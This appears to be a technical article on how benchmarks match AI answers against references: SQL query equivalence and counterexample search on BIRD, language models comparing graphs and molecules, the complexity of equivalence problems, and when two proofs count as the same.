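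Raja and colleagues make these decisions explicit. In their benchmark, two molecules are tautomers if RDKit converts them to the same canonical tautomer, and two structures are charged or neutral forms of the same molecule if their canonical SMILES strings are identical after RDKit neutralises them. A benchmark could apply either conversion before matching, but only for questions where the difference doesn't matter. If the question is which form predominates in blood, neutralising the response removes the charge difference that separates a correct answer from an incorrect one.

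### Database queries that agree by chance

SQL is the standard language for retrieving data from databases. In text-to-SQL benchmarks, a model receives a question in ordinary language and must write an SQL query that answers it. The reference answer is a query written by a person.

Suppose the question is how many customers a shop has, and the reference query uses `COUNT(*)`, which counts the rows in the customer table. A response that uses `COUNT(email)` counts only the rows with an email address. If the table has three customers who all gave an address, both queries return 3. If a fourth customer signs up without one, `COUNT(*)` returns 4 and `COUNT(email)` still returns 3.

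Most benchmarks grade queries by execution. The grader runs the response and the reference query on a test database and accepts the response if the results agree. Harmless differences in wording therefore don't affect the grade. But the grader wrongly accepts `COUNT(email)` in place of `COUNT(*)` if the test database has no missing addresses. BIRD, a widely used benchmark, compares the results as sets of rows, so a query that returns the right rows in the wrong order passes even if the answer should be a ranking.

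Two different SQL queries can return the same results on a database by chance, just as two different formulas can agree at a random point. A single database on which the results differ proves that the queries are not equivalent, as *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (2026) points out. No program can decide equivalence for all pairs of SQL queries, but a matcher can search for such a database.

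The simplest way is to generate databases at random. *SeQLean* (2026) describes a tool that fills tables with random rows, runs both queries and stops when the results differ. It then removes everything that isn't needed to produce the difference, so that a person can see the cause. For the customer count, a single row without an email address is enough to show the difference.

Random rows can miss differences that show up only for particular values. A more systematic method treats the contents of the tables as unknowns and has a constraint solver find values that make the results differ. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two queries that select the rows where `id > 1` and where `id > 2`. With one row whose `id` is $x$, the solver has to find a value that satisfies exactly one of the conditions, and the only whole number that does is $x = 2$. If no one-row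 table works, the program tries two rows per table, then three, up to a fixed limit.

The search must also respect the database's rules. If the shop requires an email address from every customer, `COUNT(*)` and `COUNT(email)` always return the same number, and a table with a missing address is not a valid counterexample. Tools differ in how many such rules they support.

A search that finds no counterexample only rules out counterexamples up to the limit. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) criticises treating this as proof that two queries are equivalent. It says that doing so would be justified if a program could calculate a number $B$ such that any two queries that are not equivalent return different results on some database with at most $B$ rows per table.

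### What a counterexample search found in BIRD

Klopfenstein and colleagues tested how much grading by execution overestimates accuracy. They obtained the queries that ten text-to-SQL systems had written for 1,533 BIRD questions, covering 11 databases. For every query that passed the official test, their tool SpotIt searched for a database with up to five rows per table on which the query and the reference returned different results. SpotIt's solver models SQL imperfectly, so they also ran both queries on each candidate database in a real database program. This confirmed the difference for 93% to 96% of the candidates, depending on the system.

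Measured accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. The researchers then reused every database that had exposed one system's query to test the other nine, which lowered the scores by up to another point. These are the five systems with the highest official scores:

| System | Official accuracy | Official rank | Accuracy after both searches | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL 32B | 71.3% | 1 | 57.8% | 4 |
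| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% | 2 | 59.1% | 1 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% | 3 | 55.0% | 6 |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2% | 4 | 59.0% | 2 |
| CSC-SQL 7B | 69.2% | 5 | 58.0% | 3 |

When SpotIt found a counterexample, it took less than four seconds on average, and allowing more than three rows per table made little difference. SpotIt could handle 94% to 97% of the query pairs. The rest kept their official verdict, so some of the accepted queries may still differ from the reference.

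However, the lower scores are not necessarily more accurate, because the reference queries contain many mistakes. One question asks for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query is meant to exclude the two normal results, "-" and "+-", with the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. But the database treats the text "+-" on its own as false, so the condition excludes only "-". The reference query and the query under test both return 28 August 1989 on BIRD's data, but SpotIt found the mistake with a single patient whose result was "+-".

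The researchers read 50 cases in which SpotIt had found a difference between CSC-SQL 32B's query and the reference query. The system's query was mainly at fault in 26% of them. In another 10%, the question was ambiguous. In one such case, one query counted patients and the other counted examinations, and the question allowed either reading. In the remaining 64%, the reference query was faulty.

SpotIt and the reused databases exposed differences in 207 of this system's queries that had passed the official test. If the sample of 50 is representative, only about 54 of them are the system's own errors, which is 3.5% of all questions. The official test would then have overestimated the system's accuracy by roughly 3.5 points rather than 13.5. This estimate is rough because the sample is small. A counterexample proves that two queries differ, but someone still has to find out which one is wrong.

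When every system disagrees with the reference query, the reference may be wrong. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the official test but differed from the reference on some other database. Klopfenstein and colleagues checked these questions by hand and found that the reference query was at fault in 31, the question was ambiguous in three, and the systems were wrong in two. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), an audit of BIRD and the harder benchmark Spider 2.0, also concludes that mistakes in the stored questions and queries are common.

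SpotIt was less useful on Spider 2.0 because it could handle only about half of the query pairs. Many of the others used functions that calculate rankings or running totals, which SpotIt doesn't support. Grading with SpotIt still lowered GPT-5's measured accuracy on 135 of the benchmark's questions from 42.2% to 36.3%.

### Language models without a program

Language models can compare any two strings, including queries that no existing tool supports. Chandak and colleagues measured high agreement between language models and people, but most of their questions had answers in numbers or words, so the result doesn't show that the models compare structures well.

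Some models did no better than guessing when judging whether two graphs were the same. *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure* (Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B on 400 pairs of different graphs and 400 pairs in which one graph was a renamed copy of the other. Depending on the model, the prompt and the notation, they correctly rejected 91.5% to 100% of the different pairs but recognised only 0% to 39.2% of the copies, so they would reject most correct responses if used as matchers.

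Gemini answered "non-isomorphic" nearly every time. It was right about every pair of different graphs but almost never recognised a copy. Telling the models to ignore the vertex names made no measurable difference to Gemini and helped the other two only somewhat. Llama recognised 39.2% of the copies when the graphs were written in one notation and 4.5% when the same graphs were written in another.

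These results are close to a worst case for language models. None of the three was a leading model in 2026, the prompt with instructions allowed no text except the verdict, and Thushalika and colleagues didn't test a reasoning mode. They also didn't test pairs of identical lists, so it isn't clear how much of the failure came from the renaming.

More recent models did better with molecules. *From Answers to States* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could judge if two SMILES strings describe the same molecule. The test had 157 matching pairs and 143 pairs in which the researchers had altered one molecule. Accuracy ranged from 71.7% for Qwen3.5 Plus to 96.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a mean of 86.9%. Even the best model got 10 of the 300 pairs wrong, although RDKit, which defined the correct verdicts, can decide each pair just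 by comparing two canonical strings.

The models also had to write out their steps, including the canonical SMILES string and formula of each molecule. On average, all the steps were right in only 29.9% of cases, so many correct verdicts didn't rest on a correct comparison. A possible explanation comes from *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025), where reasoning models generally did worse when the string listed the atoms in random order. This suggests that they partly rely on patterns in the string instead of reconstructing the molecule.

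One of Guo and colleagues' tests supports using a program for the intermediate steps. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged 63.7% of the pairs correctly when asked directly and 86.3% when it followed a template of steps. It judged every pair correctly when the researchers gave it some correct intermediate results, but not the answer.

For database queries, a program is less clearly the better grader. Singh and Bedathur (2024), in *Can the Rookies Cut the Tough Cookie?*, found that language models judged query equivalence with up to 82% accuracy, when formal tools could handle only 30% of the query pairs in their benchmark. Formal tools now cover far more of BIRD but still have gaps, as on Spider 2.0.

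Running queries and comparing their results can be less accurate than having a language model compare the queries, if the queries themselves call a language model, for example to pick out angry customer reviews. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) tested such queries on Google's BigQuery. Comparing results gave the right verdict in 52.8% of cases and accepted only 36% of the correct queries, presumably because correct queries can return different rows. Language models that compared the queries were right in 66.7% to 83.3% of cases. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 36 queries, so they are imprecise.

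Showing a language model judge the results of both queries doesn't always help. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) describes judges that invented extra requirements after seeing the returned rows, and stopped when the prompt left the rows out. But one judge caught every faulty reference query that the researchers had identified in BIRD's financial database. Comparing execution results alone can't catch these errors, because it treats the reference as correct.

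A good matcher for structured answers therefore uses a language model to extract the edge list, SMILES string or query from the response, and a program to compare it with the reference answer. The question determines whether vertex names, mirror images or row order matter, so the benchmark should record this with the reference answer. If the program can't read or handle an answer, the matcher should pass it to a language model or a person instead of marking it wrong.

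Language models can also help search for counterexamples. The tool in *SeQLean* takes a database proposed by a language model and checks whether the two queries give different results on it. If they don't, the tool discards the suggestion, so the language model's mistake can't cause a false rejection.

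## When comparing two answers is harder than checking one

A reference answer usually saves the grader work, because comparing two answers is easier than checking whether one is right. Chandak and colleagues point out that checking can sometimes be easier. If a question asks for a graph with a certain property, a short program can test for that property, but comparing the response with a reference graph may mean solving graph isomorphism, because the two graphs can name their vertices differently.

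Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, usually for the hardest inputs of each size. Four terms are needed here:

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, which means at most about $n^k$ steps for an input of size $n$ and some fixed $k$.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
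- A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time program for it would yield one for every problem in NP. If it also belongs to NP, it is NP-complete.
- A problem is undecidable if no program gives the right verdict on every input, however long it runs.

Researchers generally think that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. The question was still open in early December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*, so calling an NP-hard problem "hard" assumes that they differ.

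### The length of a shortest tour

Suppose the task is to find the length of the shortest round trip that visits each of 50 cities once, given the distances between them. If the reference answer is 2,710 km and the response is "2710 kilometres", a matcher only has to compare two numbers.

A verifier has to establish that some tour is 2,710 km long and that no tour is shorter. If the model writes out its tour, the verifier can easily check the length by adding up 50 distances. But the tour is no evidence that a shorter one doesn't exist.

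Verifying the length of the shortest round trip is NP-hard. Suppose a road map has 50 cities, and the distance between two cities is 1 if a road joins them directly and 2 if not. A round trip that visits each city once has 50 legs, so its length is at least 50, and it is exactly 50 only if every leg is a road. Verifying the response "50" therefore requires deciding whether the map has such a trip using only roads. This is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-complete, and the same construction works for any number of cities.

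The best known algorithms for finding the shortest tour of $n$ cities take roughly $2^n$ steps, as computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. For 50 cities, that is about a million billion steps.

To relate such tasks to each other, Chandak and colleagues imagine a perfect solver for one task and ask whether it could also do the other. Let $G(Q)$ be a perfect solver's answer to the question. If all correct answers are forms of the same answer, then

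$$V(Q, r) = M(Q, r, G(Q)).$$

So verifying a response takes at most one attempt at the question and one comparison. With a reference answer, the grader can skip the attempt. If the question asks for the shortest tour, someone has to find it once, when writing the benchmark, and after that each response requires only a comparison.

A reference can help even when matching fails. If the question asks for the tour itself, two tours may tie for the shortest, and a matcher that compares the order of the cities will reject one of them. But the grader can add up the distances in the response and compare the total with the length of the reference tour. This verifies the response without requiring the grader to find the shortest length, which the reference already provides.

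### A graph with a given shortest path

Chandak and colleagues' main example of the opposite case is a question that asks for a graph in which the shortest path between two vertices, $s$ and $t$, has a given length, say 2.

Breadth-first search verifies a response quickly. It assigns distance 0 to $s$, 1 to the neighbours of $s$, 2 to their unvisited neighbours, and so on until it reaches $t$. It follows each edge at most twice, so the running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

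We can test matching on graphs with four vertices, $s$, $t$, $u$ and $v$. Six edges are possible, so there are $2^6 = 64$ graphs. A graph is correct if it has no edge between $s$ and $t$, and at least one of $u$ and $v$ is a neighbour of both. There are 16 ways to choose the four edges that run from $s$ and $t$ to $u$ and $v$. In $3 \times 3 = 9$ of them, neither $u$ nor $v$ is a neighbour of both $s$ and $t$, which leaves 7. The edge between $u$ and $v$ can be present or absent, so 14 graphs are correct.

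If the question doesn't care which vertex is $u$ and which is $v$, two graphs that differ only by swapping these names count as the same answer. In every correct graph, one of the two vertices links $s$ to $t$. The table sorts the graphs by the edges of the other one:

| The other vertex is a neighbour of | No edge between $u$ and $v$ | Edge between $u$ and $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither $s$ nor $t$ | 2 graphs | 2 graphs |
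| $s$ only | 2 graphs | 2 graphs |
| $t$ only | 2 graphs | 2 graphs |
| Both | 1 graph | 1 graph |

Each of the eight cells is an equivalence class. If the reference answer is the path $s$–$u$–$t$ with $v$ unattached, a perfect matcher accepts only 2 of the 14 correct graphs. No other reference would let it accept more, because no class contains more than two graphs.

With four vertices, a benchmark could simply store eight references, but this soon becomes impossible. Half of all graphs on $n$ vertices have no edge between $s$ and $t$, and each of the other $n-2$ vertices fails to link them in three quarters of cases. The share of graphs that are correct is therefore

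$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^{n-2}\right).$$

For $n = 4$ this gives 14/64, and for $n = 20$ it gives 49.7%, or about $8 \times 10^{56}$ graphs. One reference covers at most $18! \approx 6 \times 10^{15}$ of them, one for each renaming of the other 18 vertices, so the benchmark would need more than $10^{41}$ references.

Answering the question, by contrast, becomes easier as the share of correct graphs grows. Chandak and colleagues note that someone who guesses at random and verifies each guess needs, on average, as many attempts as the number of possible responses divided by the number of correct ones. That is about 4.6 attempts with four vertices and about two with twenty. With twenty vertices, a model that tossed a coin for every edge would be right about half the time, but it would almost never get credit if graded against a single reference answer.

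### From shortest paths to graph isomorphism

Each comparison can also require a lot of computation. Suppose a graph consists of a path $s$–$m$–$t$ and any other graph $H$, with no edges between the two. The distance from $s$ to $t$ is 2 whatever $H$ is, so the combined graph is always a correct answer.

Suppose the reference contains the graph $H_1$ beside the path, and the response contains $H_2$ instead. A renaming that turns one answer into the other must keep $s$ and $t$ in place. It must also map the path to the path, because only the path is connected to $s$. The renaming must therefore map $H_1$ to $H_2$, so the two answers are equivalent exactly when $H_1$ and $H_2$ are isomorphic.

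A matcher that handles every pair of answers to this question can therefore decide whether any two graphs are isomorphic. Verifying a single answer doesn't require solving this problem, because a breadth-first search from $s$ never reaches $H$.

### How hard is graph isomorphism?

Chandak and colleagues repeatedly call graph isomorphism NP-hard in the first version of their paper, from July 2025. Nobody has proved this, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

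Graph isomorphism is in NP because a program can check a proposed renaming of the vertices edge by edge. László Babai found an algorithm that solves it in quasi-polynomial time, which is at most about $2^{(\log n)^c}$ steps for some constant $c$. This grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than $2^n$. With $c = 2$ and logarithms to base 2, an input of size 1,000 would need about $10^{30}$ steps, compared with $10^{301}$ for $2^n$. Fortnow mentions Babai's result in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) while discussing proofs that readers sometimes have to take on trust.

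If graph isomorphism were NP-hard, Babai's algorithm would give a quasi-polynomial algorithm for every problem in NP. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether a certain kind of logical formula is true for some choice of true and false for its variables. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that 3-SAT can be solved faster than most researchers had thought possible. Leaving out constants, the new algorithm takes about $2^{n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}}$ steps for $n$ variables. This is a large advance in theory, but Fortnow points out that it isn't close to a fast algorithm for all of NP.

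An older argument shows how a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a sceptic with an ordinary computer that two graphs are different. The sceptic secretly picks one of the graphs, renames its vertices at random and asks the prover which graph it was. The prover can always tell if the graphs are different. If they are the same, the renamed copy could have come from either one, so the prover can only guess and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

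If graph isomorphism were NP-complete, short exchanges of this kind could also prove that a road map has no round trip through all its cities, or that an instance of any other NP problem has no solution. Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos proved in 1987 that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse. This hierarchy is an infinite sequence of problem classes, starting with P and NP, that most researchers believe keeps growing. If it collapsed, it would stop growing after a few steps.

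AI systems solved many open problems in this field in 2026, but *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue from early October, does not list a result on graph isomorphism. The problem could still be in P.

A matcher has to decide whether two whole graphs are the same, which is the graph isomorphism problem. The similarly named subgraph isomorphism problem, deciding whether one graph contains a copy of another, is different and is NP-complete. A special case of it is finding a clique, a group of vertices that are all neighbours of each other. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, and says nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all groups of that size.

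Chandak and colleagues also say that verifying that two graphs are *not* isomorphic is NP-hard. The same correction applies, because this is the graph isomorphism problem with yes and no swapped. The example is still useful because anyone can answer "Give two graphs that are not isomorphic" by drawing two graphs with different numbers of edges, but verifying an arbitrary response is as hard as graph isomorphism.

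The correction weakens the argument about shortest paths but doesn't overturn it. Breadth-first search takes polynomial time, but no polynomial-time method is known for comparing arbitrary graphs. So matching appears to be harder than verification for this question, though nobody has proved this.

### Why the gap needs several correct answers

Matching gives the same verdict as verification when correct references cover every class of correct answers. If all correct answers form a single equivalence class, one correct reference $a$ is enough, because a response is then correct exactly when it is equivalent to $a$:

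$$M(Q, r, a) = V(Q, r).$$

Any verifier can then serve as a matcher by ignoring the reference answer, so matching can't be harder than verification. It can be much easier, as with the shortest tour, because only the matcher can use the reference.

The only correct answer to the earlier question is the Petersen graph, which is the only graph with ten vertices, three neighbours per vertex, and no cycles of three or four edges. The grader can check the response for these properties instead of computing a canonical form.

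Matching can be harder than verification only if some correct answers aren't equivalent to each other. A matcher then has to tell correct answers apart, rejecting those that aren't equivalent to the reference even though a verifier would accept them. For the shortest-path question, this means comparing the $H$ parts, which have nothing to do with the question.

If all graphs with the right distance counted as equivalent, since the question doesn't distinguish between them, the two verdicts would agree by definition. But the grader would then have to measure the distance in the response, which is verification, and the reference answer would no longer contribute anything.

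Having several classes of correct answers doesn't always make matching harder. "Name an odd number" has infinitely many, but comparing an answer of 7 with a reference of 9 is as easy as checking that 7 is odd, even though the matcher wrongly rejects the 7.

### Equivalence problems from easy to undecidable

Graphs are somewhere in the middle of the range. For each kind of answer below, the last column has a question with many inequivalent correct answers that a program can usually check quickly:

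| Kind of answer | Two equivalent answers | Deciding equivalence in general | Question that is easy to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | $(x+1)(x-1)$ and $x^2-1$ | Polynomial time with random numbers | Give a polynomial that is zero at $x = 3$. |
| Graphs | "1–2, 2–3" and "1–3, 3–2" | Quasi-polynomial time | Give a graph in which $s$ and $t$ are two edges apart. |
| Boolean formulas | "A and (B or C)" and "(A and B) or (A and C)" | coNP-complete | Give a formula that is true when A, B and C are all true. |
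| Regular expressions | `[ab]*` and `(a*b*)*` | PSPACE-complete | Give a pattern that accepts "cat" and rejects "dog". |
| Relational queries | `NOT (p OR q)` and `NOT p AND NOT q` as conditions | Undecidable | Give a query that returns exactly one row from this table. |
| Programs | Adding up 1 to $n$ in a loop, and computing $n(n+1)/2$ | Undecidable | Write a program that prints 7 within a second. |
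| Elementary formulas | $\sin 2x$ and $2 \sin x \cos x$ | Undecidable | Give a function that is greater than 100 at $x = 5$. |

If a question completely specifies what the answer must mean, as in "Write a pattern for all strings of a's and b's", all correct answers are equivalent, so verifying an answer is no easier than matching it to the reference. The table's third column shows how hard matching can get, and the last column shows when a grader can avoid it.

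Two polynomials are easy to compare by evaluating both at random points, which rarely misses a difference if the numbers come from a large enough set. Random testing is much less reliable for Boolean formulas, which combine true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". The formula "A₁ and A₂ and … and A₃₀" is true for only one of about a billion combinations of values, so random tests will almost certainly fail to distinguish it from a formula that is always false.

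Fortnow makes this contrast in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Deciding whether a Boolean formula can ever be true is NP-complete, even if the formula has only two layers of "and" and "or". A formula that can never be true is equivalent to "false", so deciding whether a formula is equivalent to "false" is the same problem with yes and no exchanged. Exchanging yes and no in NP problems gives the class coNP, and this problem is coNP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest in that class. A counterexample is a short proof that two formulas differ, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every equivalent pair.

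A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved in 1973 that deciding whether two patterns describe the same set is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that includes all of NP and coNP.

The usual method converts each pattern into a machine that reads a string letter by letter, and then compares the machines. But a short pattern can need a huge machine. To decide whether the 20th letter from the end is an "a", the machine has to keep track of the last 20 letters, because the string could end after any letter. With two possible letters, that takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, states.

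No program can decide, for every pair of relational queries, whether they return the same rows on every database. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide, for every statement in first-order logic, whether some finite structure makes it true. A database is a finite structure, and standard queries can express these statements, so no program can always decide whether a query is equivalent to one that returns nothing. Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin showed in 1977 that equivalence is decidable, though NP-complete, for queries that only combine tables, require certain values to be equal and select columns, if duplicate rows don't count.

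For programs, the undecidability of equivalence follows from Alan Turing's work on whether a program ever stops. For any program $P$, we can write a second program that takes a number $n$, runs $P$ for $n$ steps, and returns 1 if $P$ has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This second program is equivalent to one that always returns 0 exactly when $P$ never stops. No program can decide whether $P$ stops for every $P$, so no program can decide equivalence in general, even between programs that always finish.

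Richardson's theorem, proved by Daniel Richardson in 1968, applies to elementary formulas built from a variable $x$, the rational numbers, $\pi$ and $\ln 2$, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, sines, exponentials and absolute values. No program can decide for every such formula whether it equals zero for all $x$. Two formulas are equal exactly when their difference is zero for all $x$, so no matcher can compare all such formulas correctly.

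The proof uses sines to single out whole numbers, because $\sin(\pi x)$ is zero only when $x$ is a whole number. For example,

$$\sin^2(\pi x) + (x^2 - 2)^2$$

could be zero only at a whole number whose square is 2, so it never is. The same trick can encode equations with many unknowns. With absolute values, one can then build a formula that is zero everywhere exactly when the equation has no whole-number solution, and no program can decide that for every equation.

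### Why real answers are usually easier

These results are about the hardest inputs and give little information about typical ones. A Boolean formula with ten variables has only 1,024 combinations of values, so a program can try them all. For most graphs that a model is likely to write, a program needs little computation beyond colour refinement to test whether two are isomorphic.

Elementary formulas are often too simple for Richardson's theorem to apply. If two answers contain only $\sin x$, $\cos x$, rational numbers, addition and multiplication, a program can treat them as polynomials in $s = \sin x$ and $c = \cos x$ and replace $s^2$ with $1 - c^2$ wherever it occurs. The two answers are equal exactly when the resulting polynomials are the same. This also works for $\sin 2x$ if the program first expands it to $2sc$.

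Even NP-hard problems are often manageable in practice. In 2006 a program called Concorde finished proving that a tour through 85,900 points was the shortest possible. Concorde has no useful worst-case guarantee on its running time, but programs like it can routinely check whether a tour through 50 cities is the shortest. Fortnow notes that even if P and NP differ, existing solvers may work well on the problems people care about.

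A better theoretical guarantee may bring no practical gain. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that even the faster of the new 3-SAT algorithm's two versions only tries every combination until the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers people already use.

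Babai's algorithm for comparing graphs raised similar expectations. Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) describes the computer scientist Moshe Vardi's complaint that the press had oversold the algorithm's efficiency. The program nauty was already comparing graphs quickly decades earlier, though without a similar guarantee on its running time.

A problem's theoretical difficulty therefore doesn't explain why a language model fails at it. The models that Thushalika and colleagues tested missed most renamed graphs, although specialised programs easily compare graphs of ordinary size.

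Missing references are a more common problem than slow comparisons. In the shortest-path example, comparing two graphs with four vertices takes almost no time, but the matcher still rejects at least 12 of the 14 correct answers because they match no reference.

Chandak and colleagues suggest that a language model without a reference answer works better in such cases, but they didn't test this on questions with several correct answers. Breadth-first search is fast, but a language model may still make mistakes when carrying it out on a long list of edges. For a distance of 2, a program of a few lines can do the check by looking for an edge between $s$ and $t$ and, if there is none, for a vertex that is a neighbour of both.

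## Proofs: the same argument or merely another correct one

A question that asks for a proof usually has many correct answers. *Proof identity for mere mortals* (Alama, 2014) mentions one website with 99 proofs of the Pythagorean theorem and another with 240 proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders of square numbers. If a benchmark stores one proof as the reference answer, a matcher has to decide whether a response gives the same proof. Logicians have worked for decades on what "the same proof" means without agreeing on a definition that suits ordinary mathematics, but a grader can usually manage without one.

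### When are two proofs the same?

*Proof Nets and the Identity of Proofs* (Straßburger, 2006) mentions two trivial definitions of when two proofs are the same: they prove the same theorem, or they are identical as texts. Neither is useful for matching a proof to a reference. Under the first, every correct proof matches the reference, so the comparison adds nothing to checking the proof. Under the second, renaming a variable produces a different proof.

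While preparing his list of 23 open problems in 1900, David Hilbert drafted a 24th but left it out. The historian Rüdiger Thiele discovered it in Hilbert's notebooks about a century later. It is best known as a request for criteria to identify the simplest proof of a theorem, but Melikhov (2015), in *Mathematical Semantics of Intuitionistic Logic*, points out that Hilbert also asked when two proofs are essentially the same. Hilbert wanted mathematicians to keep working on two proofs of a theorem until they had derived each from the other, or until it was clear which different conditions and aids the proofs used. He didn't explain in the note what deriving one proof from another involves.

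In 1971 the logician Dag Prawitz proposed an answer, in which every permitted step removes a detour. Akbar Tabatabai (2024), in *An Introduction to Categorical Proof Theory*, gives a small example. Suppose $p$ is a proof of $A$ and $q$ is a proof of $B$. Together they prove "$A$ and $B$", and we can write this combined proof as $\langle p, q\rangle$. If the next step is to take out the first half again, written $\pi_1$, the result is a proof of $A$. But $p$ already proved $A$, so the proof reduces to $p$:

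$$\pi_1\langle p, q\rangle \;\to\; p.$$

For example, someone might prove that 17 is prime, prove that 17 is odd, combine the two into "17 is prime and odd", and conclude that 17 is prime. The reduction deletes everything except the proof that 17 is prime.

Another kind of reduction replaces a lemma with its proof wherever the main proof uses it. A proof with no detours left is in normal form, and Prawitz proposed that two proofs are the same if they have the same normal form. Normal forms are therefore the canonical forms of proofs, so a matcher could reduce the response and the reference to normal form and compare the results.

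Removing lemmas can make a proof enormous. Suppose the main proof uses lemma 1 twice, the proof of lemma 1 uses lemma 2 twice, and so on down to lemma 30. The normal form then contains $2^{30}$, or about a billion, copies of the proof of lemma 30. Straßburger mentions that a proof that fits on a page can have a normal form too large to fit in the universe.

Comparing two normal forms can take an enormous number of steps, even for a program that doesn't write them out. Richard Statman proved this in 1979 for the simply typed lambda calculus, a small formal language that can express such proofs. No program can always decide within $2^n$ steps whether two expressions of total length $n$ have the same normal form. Nor is $2^{2^n}$ enough, or any other tower of exponentials with a fixed height. This result is about the hardest inputs, so it doesn't rule out comparing the normal forms of many short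 proofs.

Straßburger also doubts that mathematicians would accept the definition. It would equate a short proof that uses three clever lemmas with an extraordinarily long proof that doesn't use them, although finding the right lemmas is most of a mathematician's work.

The definition fails completely for classical logic, the logic of ordinary mathematics, if we allow all the usual reductions. The argument uses two reductions that Melikhov describes. Let $p$ and $q$ be any two proofs of $A$, and let $C$ be any other statement. Since $p$ proves $A$, it also gives us "$A$ or $C$". Since $q$ proves $A$, it also gives us "if $C$, then $A$". Together these imply "$A$ or $A$", which is just $A$. This roundabout proof contains a detour through $C$, and there are two ways to remove it:

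- Keep $p$ and discard $q$, because "$A$ or $C$" came from a proof of $A$ in the first place.
- Keep $q$ and discard $p$, because "if $C$, then $A$" also came from a proof of $A$.

If a reduction never changes which proof we have, then $p$ and $q$ are both the same as the roundabout proof, and so the same as each other. Any two proofs of a theorem would then be the same, as under the earlier definition.

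Logicians have suggested alternatives, and Kosta Došen considered one based on how far a proof generalises. For example, we can derive $A$ from "$A$ and $A$" by taking either the first half or the second, and neither derivation contains a detour. Taking the first half also derives $A$ from "$A$ and $B$", while taking the second derives $A$ from "$B$ and $A$". The two derivations generalise differently, so they count as different proofs under this criterion.

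Straßburger's notes introduce proof nets, diagrams that connect related parts of a formula and leave out the order of the steps, so two proofs that differ only in the order of independent steps have the same diagram. Joachim Lambek treated proofs as arrows in a category, a mathematical structure in which some chains of arrows are equal. According to Straßburger, neither normal forms nor Lambek's arrows had an agreed definition for classical logic.

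### Five proofs that there are infinitely many primes

Two proofs can also be more or less alike. Nikolaou (2026), in *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, defined 19 measures of dissimilarity and applied them to five machine-checked proofs that no finite list contains all the primes:

- Euclid's proof: multiply all the primes on the list and add 1. The smallest prime factor of the result can't be on the list, because it would then divide two consecutive numbers.
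- The lemma version: the same argument, but it first proves as a lemma that every finite list misses a prime.
- The finer-grained version: Euclid's proof with one step spelled out in more detail.
- Goldbach's proof: no two of the numbers 3, 5, 17, 257 and so on, which have the form $2^{2^i}+1$, share a prime factor. Together they therefore have more prime factors than any finite list can hold.
- Furstenberg's proof: call a set of whole numbers "open" if it is a union of arithmetic progressions that extend infinitely in both directions. If there were only finitely many primes, the set containing just 1 and −1 would be open, but every non-empty open set is infinite.

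The table shows how similar the other four proofs are to Euclid's under four of the measures, where 1 means that the measure finds no difference:

| What the measure compares | Lemma version | Finer-grained version | Goldbach | Furstenberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs as written | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Normal forms | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Lemmas and axioms used | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
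| Missing primes found | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

As written, the lemma version looks no more like Euclid's proof than Furstenberg's does. Reducing the lemma version and Euclid's proof to normal form makes them identical except for variable names. But the finer-grained version has a different normal form, even though it only expands one step.

For the last row, Nikolaou ran each proof as a program that takes a finite list of primes and returns a prime that isn't on it. For the list 2, 3, 5, 7, Euclid's proof gives $2 \times 3 \times 5 \times 7 + 1 = 211$, which is prime. Furstenberg's proof appears to be about open sets, but it also gives 211, and the two proofs gave the same prime for all 1,024 lists that Nikolaou tried. Goldbach's proof gives 17 for the list 2, 3, 5, 7, because 17 is the first number in its sequence with a prime factor that isn't on the list.

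The agreement between Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs depends on a programming choice. One of Furstenberg's lemmas guarantees arbitrarily large numbers in an open set, and the program must pick one. Nikolaou's program picks the first number in a progression. If it picked the second instead, the list 2, 3 would give 13 rather than Euclid's 7, and the two proofs would no longer agree on any list.

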